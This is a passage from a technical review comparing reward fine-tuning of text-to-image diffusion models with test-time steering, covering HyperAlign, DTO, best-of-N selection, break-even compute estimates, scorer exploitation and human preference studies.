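The noise network keeps about half of ReNO's gain, measured on a score that neither method optimised. An image takes less than a second with the network and 20 to 40 seconds with ReNO. Eyring and colleagues don't report testing whether ReNO could recover the other half by starting from the network's corrected noise.

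The result depends heavily on how the training is done. When Eyring and colleagues fine-tuned SANA-Sprint itself with low-rank adapters on the same reward, instead of training a noise network, GenEval fell from 0.70 to 0.67, and with four denoising steps it fell from 0.73 to 0.62. They attribute this to reward hacking. A divergence penalty on the images is intractable for one-step generators, whereas the noise network has a usable one, so the network's advantage may come more from the penalty than from changing the noise. Either way, a failed tuning run on some reward is poor evidence that the steering gain can't be trained into the weights.

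### HyperAlign

A fixed set of weights has to work for every prompt, while steering adapts to each image. Xie and colleagues try to keep some of that adaptability with HyperAlign. They train a hypernetwork, a second network that takes the prompt, the noisy image and the noise level, and outputs a low-rank change to the frozen generator's attention weights. The generator then makes its next prediction with the changed weights. For SD 1.5, the hypernetwork has 0.4 billion parameters, most of them taken from the generator.

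HyperAlign has three versions. HyperAlign-S computes a new change at every denoising step. HyperAlign-P computes one at the start and new ones after about 5% and 20% of the run, where the behaviour of x̂₀ shifts. HyperAlign-I computes one change at the start and keeps it to the end.

None of them imitates a steering method directly. Training backpropagates the gradient of the HPSv2 score of x̂₀ into the hypernetwork and adds an ordinary denoising loss on preferred images from Pick-a-Pic. Without the denoising loss, HPSv2 rose further, to 0.313, but PickScore dropped to 20.43, below the untuned model's score.

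The table compares the three versions with DyMO, the strongest steering method in the same tests.

| SD 1.5 | Seconds per image | HPSv2 (target) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 0.250 | 20.66 | 0.11 |
| DyMO (steering) | 162 | 0.294 | 21.89 | 0.69 |
| HyperAlign-I | 3 | 0.288 | 21.94 | 0.59 |
| HyperAlign-P | 4 | 0.289 | 21.89 | 0.70 |
| HyperAlign-S | 5 | 0.296 | 22.01 | 0.77 |

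HyperAlign-S gains slightly more than DyMO on all three scores in about a thirtieth of the time. HyperAlign-I achieves 85% of DyMO's gain on HPSv2 and 83% on ImageReward, with almost no added delay. ImageReward is the better test because training on Pick-a-Pic images favours PickScore.

The gap between HyperAlign-I and HyperAlign-S suggests that adapting at each step helps. It is less clear whether adapting to each prompt helps. Xie and colleagues show that the weight changes differ between prompts, but they don't test a single fixed weight change trained with the same two losses. If that did nearly as well, HyperAlign's results would come mostly from good tuning, and the hypernetwork would add little.

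On FLUX.1-dev, HyperAlign-S raised HPSv2 from 0.307 to 0.361 and ImageReward from 1.02 to 1.25, but increased the time per image from 15 to 20 seconds. PickScore barely changed and CLIPScore fell from 0.265 to 0.260. DyMO scored below the base model on HPSv2, so steering produced no gain on that metric to preserve. HyperAlign-S reduced variety slightly as measured by LPIPS distance (0.538 to 0.497) and hardly at all as measured by DINO similarity. DanceGRPO reduced variety more on both measures. Xie and colleagues did not add a steering method on top of HyperAlign.

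### When training becomes cheaper than steering

The break-even calculation used earlier for Diffusion-DPO applies to these models too:

break-even number of images = training time / (time per steered image − time per image from the trained model)

The estimates below are for SD 1.5. They assume that the two routes give equally good images, that the first training run succeeds, and that an hour on one GPU counts the same as an hour on another. The times per image come from Xie and colleagues, except in the row for a recent look-ahead method, which previews finished images during sampling. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) puts that method's compute at two to three times that of plain sampling, which would be 6 to 9 seconds here.

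| Trained model | Training, GPU-hours | Seconds per image | Steering it replaces | Break-even, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAlign-S | 8 | 5 | DyMO, 162 s | 180 |
| HyperAlign-S | 8 | 5 | FreeDoM, 120 s | 250 |
| HyperAlign-S | 8 | 5 | Look-ahead, 6–9 s | 7,200–29,000 |
| DAV | 82 | 3 | DAS, 25 s | 13,000 |

How soon training saves time overall depends far more on the steering method it replaces than on the training itself. HyperAlign makes up its training time within an afternoon's use when compared with slow gradient methods. Compared with an efficient method, it takes thousands of images, which a public service would generate quickly and a single artist might never reach. The DAV figure is probably too high, because Lee and colleagues measured their training time on RTX 4090 cards, while the sampling times come from faster H100s.

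Xie and colleagues make a similar calculation for 1,000 images and get 83 hours for DyMO and 66 for FreeDoM. Their own times per image imply only 45 and 33 hours, but HyperAlign is still much faster, at about 9 hours.

The assumption that a single training run succeeds favours training the most. Ten trial runs to find good settings would multiply every break-even number by ten. Changing the reward also raises these numbers because, as *ProxySearch* (2026) points out, reward fine-tuning produces one tuned model per reward. A developer who expects to try five rewards on SD 1.5 would need to generate about 900 images in total, not 180, before HyperAlign-S used less compute than DyMO, and at least 36,000 before it used less than the look-ahead method.

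## Human ratings, score exploitation and the reports of released models

Almost every gain described so far is in an automatic score, which can rise without the images getting better. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking strictly, as a rise in the score while people judge the images to be worse. In a milder version, the score keeps rising after the images have more or less stopped improving. Steering and tuning can each cause either problem.

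### How much of a steering gain other scores confirm

Direct Trajectory Optimization (DTO), which edits the denoiser's predictions along the sampling path, produces very large gains on whichever score it targets. Zhang and colleagues used it to steer SDXL by HPSv2 and, in a separate experiment, by CLIPScore. In each experiment, they also generated ten images per prompt without steering and kept the one with the highest target score. They did not use VQAScore or ImageReward for steering.

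| SDXL | HPSv2 | CLIPScore | VQAScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 28.2 | 30.8 | 82.6 | 0.874 |
| Best of ten by HPSv2 | 30.9 | 31.1 | 84.3 | 1.155 |
| DTO by HPSv2 | 43.0 | 31.0 | 84.6 | 1.220 |
| Best of ten by CLIPScore | 28.3 | 33.3 | 85.4 | 0.944 |
| DTO by CLIPScore | 28.4 | 44.5 | 87.3 | 0.945 |

With HPSv2 as the target, best-of-ten achieves 18% of DTO's gain on HPSv2, but 85% of its gain on VQAScore and 81% on ImageReward. DTO's small lead on VQAScore could easily be chance (p = 0.30), but its lead on ImageReward is statistically significant. DTO's extra 12 points of HPSv2 therefore come with very little improvement on the other two scores.

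Steering by CLIPScore gives a somewhat better result. Best-of-ten again gets 18% of DTO's gain in the target score, but only 59% of its gain in VQAScore, so DTO improves the match with the prompt more than best-of-ten does. DTO also has a clearer advantage on the weaker SD 1.5, where steering by HPSv2 raised VQAScore from 70.4 to 79.2, compared with 76.9 for best-of-ten.

Zhang and colleagues argue that DTO avoids reward hacking because the other scores rise or hold steady. Their argument is reasonable under the strict definition, but anyone who looked only at HPSv2 would greatly overestimate how much the images improved.

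Steering SDXL by HPSv2 raised PickScore to 24.9 with DTO and only 23.1 with best-of-ten. An experiment on SD 1.5 that left out DTO's blending with the denoiser's own predictions shows why this is only weak support for DTO's larger gain.

| SD 1.5, steered by HPSv2 | HPSv2 | PickScore | VQAScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23.5 | 20.72 | 70.4 | 0.015 |
| DTO with blending | 40.8 | 23.41 | 79.2 | 0.702 |
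| DTO without blending | 44.5 | 23.42 | 71.4 | −0.038 |

Without the blending, ImageReward and VQAScore fell sharply, but PickScore did not change. PickScore and HPSv2, both built on CLIP, evidently share a weakness that DTO can exploit, so a rise in one does little to confirm a rise in the other. The four-arm comparison by Singhal and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because they steered with ImageReward, which is built on a different network, and checked the results with HPSv2 and GenEval.

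### Why selection does less damage

Best-of-N can make an image at most N times as likely as it was under the starting model. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's images contains an odd pattern that the scorer greatly overrates. Choosing the best of ten then returns such an image at most once in 1,000 tries. A gradient method has no such limit, because it can build the pattern into an image that didn't have it.

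Selection can still amplify a bias that is common among ordinary samples. When Ma, Tong and colleagues searched over starting noises for FLUX.1-dev, selecting by aesthetic score raised that score from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.69. Selecting by CLIPScore raised CLIPScore to 0.82 but lowered the aesthetic score to 5.68. The aesthetic predictor does not take the prompt as input, so it can give a high score to a stylish picture of the wrong thing. On a benchmark of prompts about objects and their properties, aesthetic selection reduced the score for textures from 0.63 to 0.58.

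These losses are small, and Gemini 1.5 Flash still gave higher overall ratings to the images from both searches than to the unselected ones.

Tuning on a reward can do much more harm, because each round of training starts from a model that earlier rounds have already changed. Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, a model would maximise its average reward by producing only the top-scoring images, whatever they looked like. When Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with Flow-GRPO, the reward rose but GenEval fell from 0.663 to 0.517. ImageReward rose slightly, so it did not reveal this decline.

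Best-of-N can make a kind of image at most N times as common as it is in the model being sampled, so its effect can multiply that of tuning. If tuning has already made an overrated kind of image 50 times as common, choosing the best of ten could return it up to 500 times as often as the base model would. Such compounding is most likely when tuning and steering use the same reward or closely related ones.

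### Defences against exploitation

Ma, Tong and colleagues ranked each prompt's images separately by aesthetic score, CLIPScore and ImageReward, then kept the image with the best average rank. This raised all three scores and gave the highest Gemini rating, 88.2, compared with 87.1 for selection by ImageReward alone and 84.3 without selection. On the benchmark of objects and properties, however, ImageReward alone beat the combination in all six categories, because the aesthetic score contributes nothing useful there.

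Combining rewards also helps in training. When Chen and colleagues added CLIP to the reward for Flow-GRPO, GenEval fell to 0.636 instead of 0.517, while the HPSv2.1 score still rose more than half as much as it had without CLIP.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found limits to this defence in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They tuned Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token and so isn't a diffusion model, on several rewards. HPS, the family of scores that includes HPSv2, led to garish, oversaturated colours. An object detector led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Every reward produced structural errors such as duplicated limbs and merged bodies. Using HPS and the detector together didn't prevent these errors, because combining scores can't fix an error that none of them penalises.

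*Adding a score for the missing quality.* Hong, Kao and colleagues then built 202 pairs of images, each with a clean image and one that a person had marked as containing such errors. They counted a tie as half a correct answer.

| Score | Prefers the clean image |
|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 42% |
| HPS | 53% |
| Object detector | 58% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 80% |

With 202 pairs, HPS's 53% is indistinguishable from guessing. The paper adds ArtifactReward, a vision-language model used to check whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. Finding good wording for its instructions took only about 200 example images. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS during training raised the realism score on WISE, a separate benchmark, from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Either the two goals conflict to some extent, or the aesthetic measure gives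 high scores to some unrealistic images.

HPSv2.1 is biased towards glossy pictures. Chen and colleagues found that adding the word "realistic" to the scorer's prompt lowered the score of such a picture, so their method, D²-Align, learns a similar correction as a direction in the scorer's text embedding. The correction also worked in DanceGRPO, raising CLIPScore by 6.1% and the aesthetic score by 4.7% over the uncorrected version.

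DTO's blending is the clearest example of steering that stays close to the model. It lowered HPSv2 by 3.7 points but raised ImageReward from −0.04 to 0.70. The KL penalty offers similar protection during tuning. Developers can also stop training early, although *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* points out that this only halts the run before it collapses and doesn't remove the cause.

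The artefact score and the corrected HPSv2.1 could also serve as rewards for steering. This would be worth testing on a tuned model, because both address errors that optimising the original reward further would make worse.

### What people preferred

Human studies avoid the scorers' shared weaknesses, but most are small. The studies of SPO, PNAPO, APO and D-Fusion described earlier used 10 to 40 raters and mostly tested whether a new tuning method beats Diffusion-DPO. The table lists four more studies, two of tuned models and two of steered ones.

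| Images compared | Raters | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, base and four tuned versions | 20 | 100 | D²-Align chosen as best of five in 48% of cases |
| The same five models, judged on variety | 20 | 80 sets | D²-Align first on faces, styles, layouts and tones |
| SD 1.5, base and five other methods | 2 | 50 | Mean rating out of 5: base 3.00, best-of-ten 3.31, DTO 3.60 |
| SD3, base, best-of-ten and DTO | 2 | 50 | Mean rating out of 5: base 4.04, best-of-ten 4.14, DTO 4.26 |

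The first two rows come from Chen and colleagues. Their raters saw less variety after reinforcement learning, consistent with the automatic measures. When asked which model best produced the requested range of lighting and tone, they chose the untuned FLUX.1-dev 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. The models with the highest HPSv2.1 scores were therefore visibly worse than the base model in this respect.

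The last two rows come from Zhang and colleagues and allow a rough comparison between human ratings and HPSv2. On SD 1.5, best-of-ten raised HPSv2 by 4.0 points and the human rating by 0.31. DTO added another 13.3 points of HPSv2 but only another 0.29 to the rating. Per point of HPSv2, this further gain raised the rating a little over a quarter as much as the gain from best-of-ten did. On SD3, best-of-ten achieved 17% of DTO's HPSv2 gain and 45% of its rating gain.

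These ratings are imprecise. If a method's ratings vary by about one point from image to image, the average over 50 images has a standard error of about 0.14. DTO's advantage over the base SD 1.5 is then probably real, but its advantage over best-of-ten is uncertain, and the differences on SD3 are too small to interpret. People rated ReNeg, another SD 1.5 method, at 3.35, slightly above best-of-ten, even though its VQAScore was below the base model's. The study is too small to show whether VQAScore or the average human rating was misleading in that case.

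### People compare selection with tuning

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) is a much larger study that compares steering directly with tuning. The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the tuned model was the public version trained with Flow-GRPO on GenEval's object detector. The 398 test prompts followed GenEval's templates but were not in the training set. For each prompt, a vision-language model chose the best of 16 images from the base model. People then judged whether that image and a single image from the tuned model were each correct.

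Three people assigned 6,371 labels across this and related checks, without knowing which model had produced each image. Two of them agreed on 98 of 100 images that both had labelled. The labellers judged only correctness, so an ugly image could pass.

People judged the tuned model's single image correct more often than the selected base image, by 5.5 percentage points in one check and 6.5 in a second with new images. On the images from the first check, a detector similar to the one used in training showed a gap almost twice as large, while a vision-language model similar to the one that selected the images showed no gap.

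The two judges err in opposite directions. The detector wrongly rejects more of the base model's correct images than of the tuned model's, perhaps because Flow-GRPO learned to draw objects in ways that such detectors recognise easily. The vision-language judge accepts more of the selector's mistakes. A four-arm comparison could be biased in either direction if its scorer resembles the tuning reward or the steering reward, even if the scorer is a different network.

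The result also depends heavily on the prompt. About a fifth of the prompts specified a position, such as one object to the left of another. For only 52% of these did people find a correct image among eight from the base model, whereas a single image from the tuned model was correct for 92%. On the other prompts, choosing from three base model images worked about as well as taking one tuned model image. Zhang and Liu found the same contrast with automatic scoring, so it isn't an artefact of the detector.

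Bhatnagar also generated 128 images from each model for each hard prompt. According to the automatic judges, the tuned model solved 20 prompts that the base model never solved, and missed three that the base model did solve. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved half of those 20. This supports the view that tuning mostly makes rare successes common, but for a few prompts, no realistic amount of selection among the base model's images would replace tuning.

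Choosing among the base model's images with a better selector, a vision-language model almost five times as large, narrowed the gap with the tuned model to 2.3 points in human judgements, although part of that improvement may be chance.

### No human study of all four arms

No published study appears to have shown people images from a base model and a tuned model, each with and without steering, for the same prompts. Bhatnagar's automatic judges indicate that selecting among several images also improves the tuned model's results, but in the human checks, people compared images selected from the base model's output with single images from the tuned model. Ma, Tong and colleagues report only automatic scores for their search on DPO-tuned SDXL, as do Singhal and colleagues for the fullest test of Diffusion-DPO with steering.

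The closest human study tested a change to sampling that partly undoes tuning. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) starts from models tuned on PickScore or HPSv2 with DRaFT. Its method, Annealed Importance Guidance, relies mainly on the base denoiser in the early steps and shifts to the tuned one later, so the base model can produce varied layouts before the tuned model refines them.

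In that study, 36 participants cast more than 1,500 votes. They judged the mixed sampler much better than the tuned model alone on variety and better on quality, with no loss in how well the images matched the prompt. People can therefore prefer images that score lower on a learned reward, at least when DRaFT has pushed the model hard. The study can't show whether steering adds to tuning, because it had no steered base model and the method isn't designed to raise the reward further.

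A direct test would need relatively few human ratings. The most useful comparison is between the steered base model and the steered tuned model, because it shows whether tuning still matters once steering is used. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is 2.5 percentage points, which is just small enough to distinguish a 55% preference from an even split. Three people produced about 16 times that many labels for Bhatnagar.

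### What released models report

Developers of large models have used preference tuning at a scale that most academic experiments can't match. Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) is an early example. Its developers trained rank-128 adapters with the Diffusion-DPO loss for 4,000 steps on the 2-billion-parameter model and 2,000 steps on the 8-billion-parameter one. They then asked people to compare images generated with and without DPO on 128 prompts, with about three voters per prompt for each comparison. Voters preferred the DPO versions of both models for general quality and prompt following.

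The comparison isolates the DPO stage, so it provides unusually direct evidence. Around 380 votes per comparison are enough to detect a clear preference but not a small one, and votes on the same pair aren't fully independent.

The automatic results are harder to interpret because the developers applied DPO after further training at a higher resolution, and that training may account for some of the differences in score. At 512 × 512 pixels, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.68 on GenEval without DPO and 0.71 with it. Accuracy on colours rose from 0.74 to 0.83 and on counting from 0.66 to 0.73, while accuracy on positions fell from 0.40 to 0.34.

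Later developers have combined DPO with reinforcement learning. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes three stages after pre-training. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on images that people selected for clarity, detail and realism. The second is relatively large-scale DPO, using the flow-matching loss with a constant β. The third is smaller-scale GRPO, following Flow-GRPO. The developers used more DPO than GRPO because DPO needs less computation.

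The report's DPO data differ from Pick-a-Pic. Annotators see several images that the model generated for one prompt and pick the best and the worst. Some prompts also come with a high-quality reference image, which can be used as the winner against the model's worst image. Choosing the best and worst should give clearer preferences than comparing two random images, though the report doesn't test this.

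On GenEval, the fine-tuned Qwen-Image scored 0.87, and the version with both preference stages scored 0.91. The score for object positions rose most, from 0.76 to 0.87, followed by the score for matching attributes to objects, from 0.77 to 0.83. Diffusion-DPO had no such effect on positions in SD 1.5 or Stable Diffusion 3, while Flow-GRPO had a very large one in Stable Diffusion 3.5. GRPO may therefore account for much of the improvement in Qwen-Image, but this is only a guess because the report gives no score between the two stages.

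The human evaluation tested the complete Qwen-Image model. On AI Arena, a platform built by the Qwen team, more than 200 evaluators compared anonymous pairs of images on about 5,000 prompts. Each model took part in at least 10,000 comparisons, enough to rank the models reliably. Qwen-Image came third, 30 Elo points behind Imagen 4 Ultra Preview and more than 30 ahead of GPT Image 1. A 30-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons. Because Qwen-Image also differs from its rivals in architecture, data and size, its rank doesn't isolate the effect of DPO.

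By 2026, some developers were putting more effort into the reward. *Lens* (2026), the report on a text-to-image model of that name, describes DPO-style methods as simpler and more stable than online reinforcement learning, but its developers chose reinforcement learning, with a rubric that gives the scorer explicit criteria for judging each image. These may leave less room for the hidden biases found in HPSv2, but they can't prevent errors that the rubric doesn't cover.

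Work on large models also uses selection during sampling. Bhatnagar cites SANA 1.5, which raised its GenEval score from 0.81 to 0.96 by using a vision-language model to choose the best of 2,048 images per prompt. This is a large gain, but few people would generate that many images to get one. Flow-GRPO reaches about the same score on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a single image.

Developers have little reason to separate these effects in their technical reports, because they want the best final model and a full comparison would require running each later stage both with and without DPO. Outsiders can make that comparison only if the developer releases the weights from before each stage, as is the case for SD 1.5 and SDXL. A released model may also already include preference tuning. If researchers steer such a model and call it the base model, their results show what steering adds to tuning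 but not what tuning contributed.
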